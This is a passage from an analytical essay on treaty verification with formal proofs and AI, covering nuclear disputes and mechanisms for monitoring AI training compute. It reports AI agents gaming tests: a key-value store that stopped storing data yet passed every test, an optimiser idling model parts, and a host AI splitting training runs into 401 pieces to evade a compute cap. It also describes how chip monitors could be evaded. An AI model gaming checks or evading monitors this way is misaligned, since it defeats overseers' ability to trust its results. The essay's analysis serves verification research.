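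Grossi's report of 13 November 2026 was no better. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* quotes him as writing that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared material. The Iranian news site Tabnak (2026), which published a Persian version of the report, points out that this does not prove Iran has diverted anything. The report also covers an enrichment plant that Iran declared in June 2025 and that inspectors were due to visit on the day the attacks began. According to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

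Iran bases its case on who caused the break. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the IAEA's board that month that the loss of continuity "has a cause", which he said was the attacks on sites under IAEA inspection. Mehr News' *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats* quotes his complaint that the agency was blaming "the victim rather than […] the aggressors". Iran also argues that it can't be obliged to accept normal inspections while the United States threatens further strikes. It also has a practical reason to resist, because military action followed IAEA findings twice within eighteen months and a precise list of the uranium's locations would identify targets.

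The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its inspection agreement under any circumstances, although it acknowledges that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that, at the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

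Najafi is right that the attacks broke the continuity of the uranium record, but Iran had ended the centrifuge record three years earlier, after the United States withdrew from the agreement. Whoever is to blame, the IAEA cannot find the uranium. Treating any loss of custody as a treaty violation would punish a state for being bombed, but excusing every loss with an outside cause would let a state use an attack as cover for moving its material.

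### What could still close the gap?

If Iran let the inspectors back in and showed them all the uranium, they could weigh it, measure its enrichment and compare the results with the June 2025 totals. That would largely restore the record for uranium, because the IAEA has a good starting figure. If Iran showed them 400 kg of the most enriched material and said the other 40.9 kg was under a collapsed tunnel, they would have to dig to check. If the attacks had scattered some of the uranium, the inspectors might never know the exact amount.

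An AI could help with this work by reconciling the plants' operating records, looking for vehicles in thousands of satellite images, and certifying that a proposed account of the missing material is consistent with every surviving measurement. But if the records fit both the possibility that 40.9 kg is under the rubble and the possibility that it left by lorry, the AI could produce a valid certificate for each. The inspectors would need new physical evidence to choose between them.

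The IAEA (2026) has noted that the longer it cannot verify the material, the greater the risk that it will be unable to give any assurance. Most useful precautions have to be in place before anything goes wrong. The parties can fit two seals of different designs, divide samples when they collect them, and agree which measurements to repeat after an interruption. They can also have each camera send its footage abroad as it records. A host that later ends its cooperation could then stop the recording, but the monitor would keep the footage it had already received.

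## Who decides what the formal specification says?

Even if every camera has sent its footage abroad in time, every signature is valid, and both sides accept the record as genuine, someone still has to decide whether the treaty allows the recorded activity. In the hall of chips, that decision depends on a specification that may leave out something the negotiators meant to limit.

### The requirement gap and the model gap

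Krentsel and colleagues give two reasons why a program with a correct proof can still disappoint the people who ordered it. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what those people want and the requirements they wrote down. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions the proof assumes and the conditions in which the program will run.

One example is a key-value store, a program that saves values under names and returns them on request. An AI agent had to make it faster, and the agent's version ran about six times as fast and passed every correctness test. But it no longer stored the values. The benchmark generated its values by a predictable rule, so the program kept only the rule's starting number and recomputed each value on request.

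The developers had a requirement gap because they had never written down that a store must keep whatever its users put in. They also had a model gap because real users' values, unlike the benchmark's, follow no rule. Random test values would have closed the model gap but left the requirement unwritten. Even if the developers had written it down, the old benchmark could not have caught a program that broke it.

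Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can, in general, certify that either gap is closed. To certify that the requirement gap is closed, someone would have to show that the written requirements permit exactly the behaviour that the people concerned would accept, in every situation. But people know more than they can put into rules, and they often discover what they want only when they see a result. A manager may not realise that large refunds need human approval until an AI agent has paid one out. Training a program to predict people's judgements would not help, because it could match every past judgement and still get the next one wrong.

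The model gap is whatever the assumptions leave out, so nobody can find it by reasoning from the assumptions. A more detailed model may also leave something out. Real-world tests help, but some conditions are too rare or dangerous to test, and others arise only after testing ends.

Their claim is about open and changing systems, and they accept that some narrow tasks are different. An 8-bit adder takes two numbers, x and y, from 0 to 255 and must output (x + y) mod 256. It has only 65,536 possible input pairs, so engineers can state the requirement completely and prove that the circuit meets it, though the proof will not cover the circuit's speed or temperature. Adding up the readings in the hall's ledger is a task of this kind, but deciding which readings to include is not, because that depends on what the negotiators meant by "training".

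### Proofs that left out the property that mattered

Philipp found both kinds of fault in the security software that his AI agents had written and proved. One component was FrodoKEM, a method of agreeing on a secret key that is meant to resist attacks by quantum computers. Its encoder should pack the bits of a message into a grid of numbers, with two bits per number in the smallest version and more in the larger ones, but the agent's encoder always packed two. The program still met every proof obligation and passed the official test examples for the smallest version. Only the examples for the larger versions exposed the error.

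Philipp calls this a correct proof of a wrong specification, though "incomplete" is more exact. The obligations for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors, such as reading past the end of a list, and a program can encode the wrong message without making such an error. Treaty partners who hear that a program is "verified" should therefore ask which properties the proof covers.

The second fault involved SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Each end computes the encryption keys by combining four items in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Again the program met every obligation. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, appeared to work because it did not depend on the order, but the connection failed at the first encrypted packet. If Philipp had tested the agent's program only against a copy of itself, both ends would have made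 the same swap and the connection would have worked.

In both cases, an answer from outside the project exposed the fault. States could use the same method by agreeing, before they sign, on a few dozen worked examples and the verdict each should get. Their engineers would then run the formal specification on all of them. This would catch misreadings that affect the listed examples, but a specification can pass them all and still be wrong about a case nobody thought of.

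### A prover that searches for loopholes

Suppose the treaty for the hall exempts any training run of fewer than 10^22 operations, so that researchers need not report every small experiment. The host wants to use 2.3 × 10^25 operations for training, which is above the cap of 2 × 10^25. Its AI suggests stopping one large run at intervals, saving the model and continuing from it as a new run. If the host splits 4 × 10^24 operations into 401 runs this way, each falls just below 10^22 and is exempt. The ledger then shows a training total of 1.9 × 10^25, which is under the cap, although every reading is true and every exemption is based on a real clause.

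A good lawyer could also find this trick. The drafters could block it by adding together all runs that continue the same model, but the AI could then look for another. Krentsel and colleagues point out that agents test candidate solutions far faster than people do, and learn from each rejection what the test rewards. A treaty checker makes this easier because the host has its own copy and can try thousands of ways of labelling the quarter's work before submitting one.

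This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. In one case collected by Krentsel and colleagues, an optimiser had to balance the load between the parts of an AI model, and improved its score by sending some parts no work. A government that tells its AI only to keep the certified total below the cap may get a similar result. A better prover makes the problem worse, because it finds loopholes that a weaker one would miss, while the checker can enforce only the rules it has.

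The obvious defence is for each side's AI to search the draft treaty for loopholes before the treaty is agreed. Krentsel and colleagues recommend a similar search, in which reviewers look for solutions that satisfy the requirements but defeat their purpose. But a state that finds a loophole has a reason to keep quiet about it and use it later. Each side should assume that its rival has found at least the loopholes that its own AI found, so both may gain from closing the ones that both could use. A loophole that suits only one side, perhaps because only that side has many small data centres, will probably stay in the text unless the other side finds it too.

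### When an AI drafts the specification

The checker can reject a faulty certificate but not a faulty specification, because it checks certificates against the specification. An AI that drafts the specification therefore becomes part of the trusted base again, even if a different AI produces the certificates. Philipp accepts this for most of his collection, where the agent wrote the specification and a human reviewed it. For one component, a lookup table, a human wrote the specification, so the agent did not set its own goal.

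Human reviewers can miss faults in a specification. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right, and describes one that experts overrated. GPT-4 had written it for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. Lahiri's group found the fault automatically by checking whether the specification rejected altered versions of correct answers. They fixed it by also requiring every common element to appear in the result.

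*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tests another safeguard. A reviewer who has just read "remove the first element" expects the formal specification to do that, and may overlook a detail that contradicts this expectation. To avoid this, one AI model translates the specification into plain English without seeing the original request, and a second model compares the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the first element of a list, but the specification kept everything up to the second-last position. The first model wrote that the result contained all elements except the last, and the second model spotted the mismatch.

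The method was tested on 3,234 pairs of requests and formal texts in four formal languages. About a third of the formal texts were rewrites with the same meaning, so a model could not score well just by detecting edits. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful texts that the method accepted and the percentage of faulty texts that it caught.

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
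|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model sees both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common errors | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

Most of the gain over the second method came from fewer false alarms, and in Lean the share of faulty texts caught fell from 95.9 to 88.4 per cent. This is the wrong trade for a treaty, because negotiators can clear up a false alarm in an afternoon but may live with a missed fault for years. The advantage nearly disappeared with the strongest judge, which scored above 91 when given both texts. For that comparison, the two-step method gave the judge the formal text as well as its translation. All the specifications were short, and nobody had written the faulty ones to fool the translator, as a hostile drafter might.

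Blind translation may be more useful when people do it. Each state could appoint a logician who has not seen the treaty to write out what the formal clauses require. The negotiators could then compare the two accounts with the treaty's text.

Another check is to formalise a task's description and tests independently, then look for conflicts between them. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) have one AI agent formalise the description of a programming task and another formalise its tests. A third agent connects the two, and Lean's kernel checks a proof that no program could satisfy both. When they deliberately spoiled the tests in a set of tasks, their system, using GPT-5.6 Sol, proved a conflict in 51.1 per cent of them. They audited 60 of the certificates by hand and judged 52 to be faithful to the original task and tests. The kernel had also accepted the other eight, which proved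 conflicts between formal texts that did not properly represent the originals.

Two governments could each formalise the treaty in private and then have an AI search for a case on which their versions disagree. Both sides could easily confirm a disagreement by running the case through both versions. They would then have to settle what they meant. Lahiri describes a similar system for programmers, called TiCoder, which shows them inputs on which candidate programs give different answers and asks which answer is right. In a small study with 15 professional developers, it raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40 to 84 per cent. Negotiators might likewise find it easier to say whether a particular run counts as training than to agree on a general definition.

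### When the parties never agreed

Krentsel and colleagues write about people who fail to put what they want fully into words. A treaty has at least two parties, who may want different things. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), a report by an international group of experts for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, notes that ambiguity in a treaty may be deliberate. Negotiators who cannot agree on a definition sometimes choose a word that each side can read in its own way.

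Translation can produce the same result by accident. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned underground nuclear explosions that spread radioactive "debris" beyond the testing state's borders. The equally authoritative Russian text used *osadki*, which is closer to "fallout". When Soviet tests leaked only radioactive gas across the border, the two sides disagreed about whether this was a breach.

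To write a formal specification, the negotiators would have had to decide about gas before they signed. That would sometimes prevent a later quarrel, but it could also prevent the treaty from being agreed. Some obligations cannot be formally defined. GCSP gives the example of the promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty to pursue disarmament negotiations "in good faith", which it says has no objective measure. For such clauses, the specification should allow a third verdict besides "complies" and "does not comply". SpecGuard has one, "inconclusive", and returned it in about 35 per cent of its runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. Under a treaty, inconclusive cases would go to a commission of diplomats.

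The parties must also decide whether the treaty's words or the specification prevails if they conflict. If the words prevail, the monitor can accept a certificate as valid and still accuse the host of a breach, so the host has less reason to produce one. If the specification prevails, a host that splits its training into 401 pieces has done nothing illegal. As a compromise, the specification could prevail for past quarters, and either side could demand a correction for future ones. The host would then keep whatever it gained from a loophole before the correction took effect.

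### The range of a missile

Even a precise definition may leave a dispute unsettled. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. It defined a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel, so a state could not make a missile legal just by flying it shorter distances.

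From 2014 the United States accused Russia of breaking this ban, and it later named the missile as the 9M729. In November 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, described how he believed Russia had done it. He said Russia first tested the missile from a fixed launcher at ranges well beyond 500 km, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia then tested the same missile from a mobile ground launcher at ranges below 500 km. Coats said that combining the two series of tests had allowed Russia to develop a banned weapon.

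Russia replied that the 9M729 could fly at most 480 km. On 23 January 2019 its defence ministry invited journalists and foreign military attachés to a park near Moscow, where it displayed the missile's launch canister and launcher. Officers said that the 9M729 was a modernised version of a permitted missile, the 9M728, and that its heavier warhead shortened its range by 10 km. The United States did not attend, saying that observers cannot tell how far a missile can fly by looking at it on display.

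The American objection was sound. Under the treaty's definition, a missile's range depends on how much fuel the tank holds and how fast the engine burns it, and the closed canister showed neither. But outsiders could not check the American case either, because the United States did not publish the tracking data, which would have revealed how it monitored Russian tests.

The two governments therefore disagreed about the facts rather than the meaning of "500 km", and above all about whether the missile on the fixed launcher was the same as the one on the mobile launcher. Settling that depended on sensors and chain of custody, and the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001. An AI could have computed and certified the range from an agreed tank volume and fuel consumption, but the two sides had agreed on neither. The treaty ended in August 2019 with the dispute unresolved.

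Some of Russia's own accusations concerned definitions. It claimed that American missile-defence sites in Europe had launchers that could fire banned cruise missiles, because similar launchers on ships fired Tomahawks. The United States answered that the launchers on land had never fired one. A specification would have had to define whether a launcher counts as banned based on what it could fire or what it has fired.

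### Counting the computing behind an AI model

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of general-purpose AI models have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations. In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on how to count these operations. Broadly, developers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, including any used to generate artificial training data.

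The guidelines offer two ways to estimate the number. One works from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, each chip's top speed and the fraction of that speed it achieved on average. The other works from the model. For the usual kind of language model, it is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it was trained on.

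Suppose a model has 100 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^24 operations, which is 10 per cent below the threshold. Now suppose another model of the same size wrote 8 trillion of those tokens. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a rule that also counted this work would add 1.6 × 10^24 operations. The total for the same model would then be 1.06 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

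The hardware method can also change the total. If the developer used the hall's 10,000 chips for 30 days at 35 per cent of their top speed, the total is 9.1 × 10^24. At 40 per cent, it is 1.04 × 10^25. The Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it to be accurate within 30 per cent. If a developer reports 9 × 10^24, the true total could therefore be as high as 1.17 × 10^25.

This tolerance is reasonable for a regulator that wants to know which models deserve attention and can ask a company for more information. It would cause trouble between rivals, because each side's AI could choose the method and average speed that suited its side and certify the arithmetic. The two certificates could then put the same model on opposite sides of the limit.

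### One magnitude, two yields

The United States and the Soviet Union had a dispute of this kind for more than ten years. On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both sides promised to observe the limit from 1976, although neither had ratified the treaty.

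van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, recount how the limit came about. The director of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but before the Soviets could respond, his secretary of state raised the figure to 150 because the secretary of defense would accept nothing lower. Seismologists could have monitored any of the three. Since designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, the two governments also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

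The treaty limited the yield, but a distant seismometer records only how the ground moves. Seismologists first work out a magnitude from the waves at many stations and then convert it into a yield. The general formula is

m = A + B log₁₀ Y

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants that seismologists work out from explosions of known yield. The United States took its constants from its own tests in Nevada and from French tests in the Sahara.

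Those constants did not suit the main Soviet test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The hot rock deep beneath Nevada absorbs much of the energy in seismic waves, whereas the older, cooler rock beneath Kazakhstan lets more of it through. The same bomb therefore produces a larger magnitude in Kazakhstan. Murphy published a formula for Nevada in 1981, for explosions below the water table, and Ringdal and colleagues published one for Semipalatinsk in 1992:

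Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y

Semipalatinsk: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

For an explosion of magnitude 6.0, the Nevada formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 3.92)/0.81 = 2.57, so the yield is about 370 kilotons. The Semipalatinsk formula gives log₁₀ Y = (6.0 − 4.45)/0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons.

| Magnitude | Yield by the Nevada formula | Yield by the Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 119 kt | 34 kt |
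| 5.8 | 209 kt | 63 kt |
| 6.0 | 370 kt | 117 kt |
| 6.2 | 653 kt | 215 kt |

A Soviet test of magnitude 5.8 or 6.0 was legal under one formula and a clear breach under the other. If both governments had had today's AI systems, each could have certified its own verdict from the same seismic records. Both certificates would have been valid, because they would have used different specifications.

### How the accusations arose

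American scientists had known since the 1960s that the Nevada formula did not work everywhere. In 1965 the United States exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons. Yet from 1976 the Air Force centre that monitored foreign tests reported Soviet yields well above 150 kilotons. The Carter administration protested in private, and the Soviet government rejected the charge.

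In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for Soviet tests. The panel wanted to be sure of not underestimating them, however, and recommended a correction only about half as large as the data suggested. The two published formulas show how much this mattered. For a 150-kiloton explosion, they differ by 0.4 units of magnitude. With a correction of only 0.2, every Semipalatinsk test above about 81 kilotons would appear to break the limit. (The government's own constants were secret, so this is only an illustration.)

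The panel's caution would have been sensible if its only worry had been missing a violation, but it led to repeated false alarms. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. According to GCSP, European authorities, who had experience of Eurasian rock, found the same observations consistent with yields below 150 kilotons.

Many American scientists also rejected the charge. In 1984 *Yields of Soviet underground nuclear explosions from seismic surface waves* used a different type of wave to calibrate the formula for the Soviet site, and confirmed a large bias. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the incorrect claims of cheating on the failure to allow for differences between the sites. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, examined Soviet compliance in *Seismic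 Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties*. According to van der Vink and Paine, that study found that a few estimates still exceeded 150 kilotons after the best correction, but by no more than one would expect from random error.

On the other side, *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, argued that distant seismic methods were not accurate enough for effective verification. American officials put the uncertainty at a factor of two, meaning that if the true yield was 150 kilotons, 95 per cent of estimates would fall between 75 and 300. Pentagon witnesses told Congress that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons might really have been twice that, and treated the difference as room for the Soviets to cheat.

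van der Vink and Paine reply that a 300-kiloton test had less than 1 chance in 40 of registering as 150 or below, and the same chance of registering above 600. A state that wanted to cheat could not choose which way the error would fall. This is a good answer for random errors, which seismologists can also reduce by combining methods. Two independent methods, each with an uncertainty factor of 2, give a combined factor of about 1.6, and three give 1.5. But a bias moves every estimate in the same direction, so a state that knew about a bias in its favour could have relied on it. In this case the bias made the Soviets look guilty.

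In June 1988 the head of the American arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, and gave this as the reason for calling violations likely. He treated a weakness in American measurement as evidence against the Soviet Union.

Van der Vink and Paine believe that the administrations kept the argument going to delay a complete ban on testing. Their account of these motives calls for some caution, because they favoured such a ban themselves and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations around the Soviet test site. Their case about the formula does not depend on the administrations' motives.

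The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, data with which the Americans could have calibrated their formula for Kazakhstan. But the exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators opposed ratification because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields. Without ratification, the United States did not get the data that would have helped to measure them. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

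### The Joint Verification Experiment

President Reagan wanted to replace distant seismology with CORRTEX, which measures a bomb's yield at the test site. Engineers lower a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. As the shock wave spreads through the rock, it crushes the cable from the bottom up, and a recorder at the surface measures how fast the cable gets shorter. A formula then converts the shock wave's speed into a yield.

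This measurement also depends on a formula and on the type of rock, though the administration called it direct. For an American test of 62 kilotons in granite, analysts' estimates ranged from 45 to 175 kilotons and averaged 110 when they used 4.5 milliseconds of data, but averaged 60 when they used 3.7 milliseconds. The analysts knew which stretch of data to use because they had experience of tests of that size in that rock. A one-metre error in the distance from the bomb to the cable could also change the estimate by about 50 kilotons. For large tests in familiar rock, the administration claimed an uncertainty factor of 1.3. OTA concluded that well-calibrated seismic methods could do about as well.

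In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiment, in which each exploded a device at its own test site while the other measured the yield there. According to press reports that van der Vink and Paine cite, CORRTEX measured the American explosion at between 155 and 163 kilotons, above the legal limit, while distant Soviet seismometers measured it at 140. The American government declared that the test had complied. It was probably right, since the CORRTEX figures exceeded the limit by less than the method's margin of error, but it had not given Soviet tests the same benefit of the doubt.

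GCSP reports that both sides considered the experiment a great success. It gave the Americans a case with a known answer for checking the seismic formula, as the official test examples did for FrodoKEM. The Soviet Union had also given the United States the yields of five past tests, but those were its own figures. If it had understated them all by a quarter, the Americans would have calibrated their formula to read a quarter too low, and a future test of 200 kilotons would have looked like 150. Measuring an explosion themselves allowed the Americans to check the declared figures.

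The American government then softened its accusations, and its annual report of February 1990 no longer referred to "likely" violations, only to past evidence that had suggested them. The two sides negotiated a new protocol that provided for on-site measurements of yield and for seismic monitoring of every test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the experiment with leading to the treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990.

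The protocol settled how the two sides would measure future tests, but they hardly used it because both countries soon stopped testing. GCSP counts two American tests monitored under the protocol and no Soviet ones. The protocol also did not establish the yield of each earlier Soviet test. Seismologists kept improving the formula for Semipalatinsk long after the site closed in 1991. *Seismic Magnitudes of Underground Nuclear Explosion Signals and Their Uses* (2020) presents a new formula that closely fits yields Russia announced in the early 1990s.

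A treaty whose specification includes such constants therefore needs a rule for changing them. Rerunning old certificates with new constants is more delicate than rerunning them after a bug fix, because a host that was just below the limit under the old constants might be above it under the new ones. The parties should agree beforehand that new constants apply only to later tests. They should also calibrate the formula before the limit takes effect, when neither side has accused the other of breaking it.

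## What would have to be trusted in an agreement on AI computing?

No limit on AI training exists, so rivals could still calibrate their instruments before one takes effect. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed only to keep talking about advanced AI and to set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, experts do not expect the talks to cover comprehensive rules.

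Proposals go much further. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want a coalition led by the two countries to restrict the scale of AI training. An article in War on the Rocks considers a narrower agreement, under which each state would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing and let the other monitor it.

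A certificate could verify the arithmetic in either case, but the monitor would still have to trust the same six premises as in the hall of 10,000 chips. A sound checker is no harder to build for AI than for other treaties, and the counting rules would cause the disputes already described. The other four premises are unaltered readings, accurate sensors, unbroken custody and the absence of hidden halls. Assurance of these depends on equipment that mostly doesn't exist yet.

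Baker and colleagues divide the monitor's task into four questions. Did the declared chips do the declared work? Did that work obey the rules? Did the same chips do anything else? Does the host have other chips somewhere? A host that wants to cheat will do it where the monitor's answer is weakest, and strong answers to the other three questions won't stop it.

The proposal has six layers: security features inside the chips, taps on network cables, analog sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Each complete layer is meant to answer all four questions alone, with the others as backups. The layers are less independent than this suggests, because the taps and the sensors would probably both need the same separate computers to analyse their data.

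### Chips that report on themselves

The most direct way to find out what an AI chip is doing is to have it keep a record. In this approach, called attestation, each chip would run only approved system software, log the programs and data it processes, and sign the log with a key stored inside it. Baker and colleagues call the signed records "workload certificates", but they are not certificates in the sense used here, because a checker can confirm only the signature, not that the chip did the recorded work.

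A related feature, *confidential computing*, keeps data encrypted so that only an agreed program can read it. The monitor could use it to test the host's model without seeing the model or showing the host the test questions.

For this to work, the monitor must trust the chip's designer, its manufacturer, whoever manages the keys, and everyone who has handled the chip since. Such features have a mixed record. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module with a high security certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Anyone who extracts a key can sign false records, and engineers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

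*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a May 2026 meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, adds that current confidential computing is usually impractical for the largest models. It also says that attestation by the chips is probably not enough on its own against a state that controls the data centre.

### Taps on the cables

Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results. A network tap copies some of this traffic, and the monitor can compare a random sample with what the declared work should have produced. The monitor no longer has to trust the host's chips, but it has to trust that the tap copies faithfully and that no cable bypasses it. A tap between servers also misses work that stays inside one server. Baker and colleagues say that the strongest versions of this method would need redesigned hardware next to the chips.

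The host also worries that a tap could be built to steal the model. Like the analog warhead detector, two recent designs are meant to keep the part both sides must trust as simple as possible. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a gateway device that captures a cluster's traffic. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, the only parts that both sides must trust are analog components that both can inspect.

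Under the second design, the host keeps the evidence and gives the monitor something like a cryptographic fingerprint of it. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the data, but the host can't swap the data later without changing the fingerprint. The monitor then picks a random subset of the data, and the host must put the originals of that subset into a secure computer that outputs only an agreed result. As with the random choice of measuring devices, the host commits itself before the monitor chooses.

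### Re-running the work on a trusted cluster

Baker and colleagues describe a place where this could happen, which they call a *trusted cluster*. The monitor supplies, guards and runs the computers. The host controls the room they are in, blocks cables and radio waves, and checks what the operators take out. The monitor can therefore be confident that nobody has rigged the computers, and the host can be confident that its secrets stay inside.

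On this cluster, the monitor re-runs randomly chosen pieces of the declared training and compares its results with the host's. In the hall, the host might divide its declared 1.9 × 10^25 operations into 1,000 pieces. If it invented 5 per cent of them, re-running 60 would give the monitor about a 96 per cent chance of picking at least one invented piece. Those 60 pieces contain about 1.1 × 10^24 operations, which 500 similar chips could do in 26 days at full speed.

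The host would reveal very little information. If each of the 60 comparisons produces a yes or a no, the monitor gets 60 bits, whereas a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 1.6 trillion bits at 16 bits per parameter.

An honest re-run may still give slightly different results, because computers round as they add. If a computer keeps three digits, 1.00 + 0.004 + 0.004 comes to 1.00 when it adds from left to right, but 1.01 when it adds the two small numbers first. AI chips do not always add in the same order. The monitor therefore has to allow some difference, and a host could try to exploit that allowance. At the May workshop, Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented work on a prototype that overcomes this problem for *inference* (running a finished model).

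Baker and colleagues also warn that a host that never did the work might construct data that pass the comparison, so the monitor would need further tests. Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work leads to the declared result. The chips may have done other work too, which is why the proposal combines re-running with sensors.

### People

The remaining three layers need no new technology. A whistleblower may report a hidden training run, an employee may contradict a colleague in an interview, or an intelligence agency may intercept a message. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation, but that their effectiveness depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices.

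If 50 people know about a hidden run and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that somebody does is 92 per cent. With five people it is 23 per cent. As AI takes over more of the research, a hidden run will need fewer people, so a report will become less likely. A witness may also be mistaken or planted by a rival. The monitor should therefore use testimony mainly to decide where to inspect.

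| Mechanism | What it observes | Who supplies it | What the monitor must trust | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Programs and data on each chip | The chip's maker | The maker, the supply chain and the secrecy of the keys | On sale, but probably not secure against a state |
| Network taps | Data moving between chips or servers | Either side, to a design both have vetted | The tap, and that no cable bypasses it | Design stage |
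| Analog sensors | Current, power or heat | The monitor, after the host has vetted them | The sensor, its position and the reference recording | Laboratory tests |
| Re-running on a trusted cluster | Whether declared work gives the declared result | The monitor supplies the computers and the host guards the exits | That the inputs are the ones the host really used | Prototype work for inference, research for training |
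| People | What staff know or intelligence agencies learn | Staff and governments | The witnesses, and that enough people know | Usable now, with uncertain results |

### The current drawn by one chip

A chip's electric current varies with the work it does, and a monitor can measure that current without the chip's help. The usual method is to record many labelled examples of training and other work, fit a classifier to them, and apply it to the host's chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, did this for 17 models on an Nvidia H200, a high-end AI chip. Their classifier recognised training with 97 per cent accuracy in model families it had not seen. Against one unfamiliar way of hiding training, detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent, though a second test raised it to at least 98 per cent.

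With this method, the monitor has to think of each disguise before the host uses it. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested an alternative that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* had described. The host declares everything the chip will do, the monitor records the chip doing it, and a detector later flags any work that doesn't resemble the recordings. Kimpson found no earlier test of this approach that used signals measured outside the chip.

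He clamped a coil around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current at about 200,000 readings a second. The chip ran a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and idling.

The detector cuts the current into five-second windows and describes each with 25 numbers. Kimpson fitted it on recordings of declared work, and it gives a window a higher score the less the window resembles that work. He then set the threshold at the score that only 5 per cent of windows exceeded in separate recordings of declared work. An alarm starts when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

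The detector had no examples of training to learn from, but it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the windows that contained prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. In a continuous test on a separate day, he hid training episodes lasting 5 seconds to 4 minutes inside declared work. The detector caught all 188 episodes that he scored, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

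The chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours, which makes the false-alarm figure less impressive. The detector raised no alarms during the other 28 minutes, when the chip was generating text, but a test that short can't rule out a rate of six an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour in the hall. The monitor could ignore alarms unless many chips raise them together, as they would during a large training run, but a software update might also trigger alarms on many chips at once.

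An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. When Kimpson ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the detector was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation and may have an innocent explanation.

He also acknowledges that the disguises did not adapt to the detector, whereas a state could practise against a copy of the detector. He tested only one chip and one small model. A company that serves many models would have to declare far more kinds of work, and the monitor would have to record them all. He assumes that the monitor owns the coil and that the host can't touch it. If the coil were in the host's own building, the monitor would need seals, cameras and regular inspections to prevent tampering.

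### What if the host trains during the recording?

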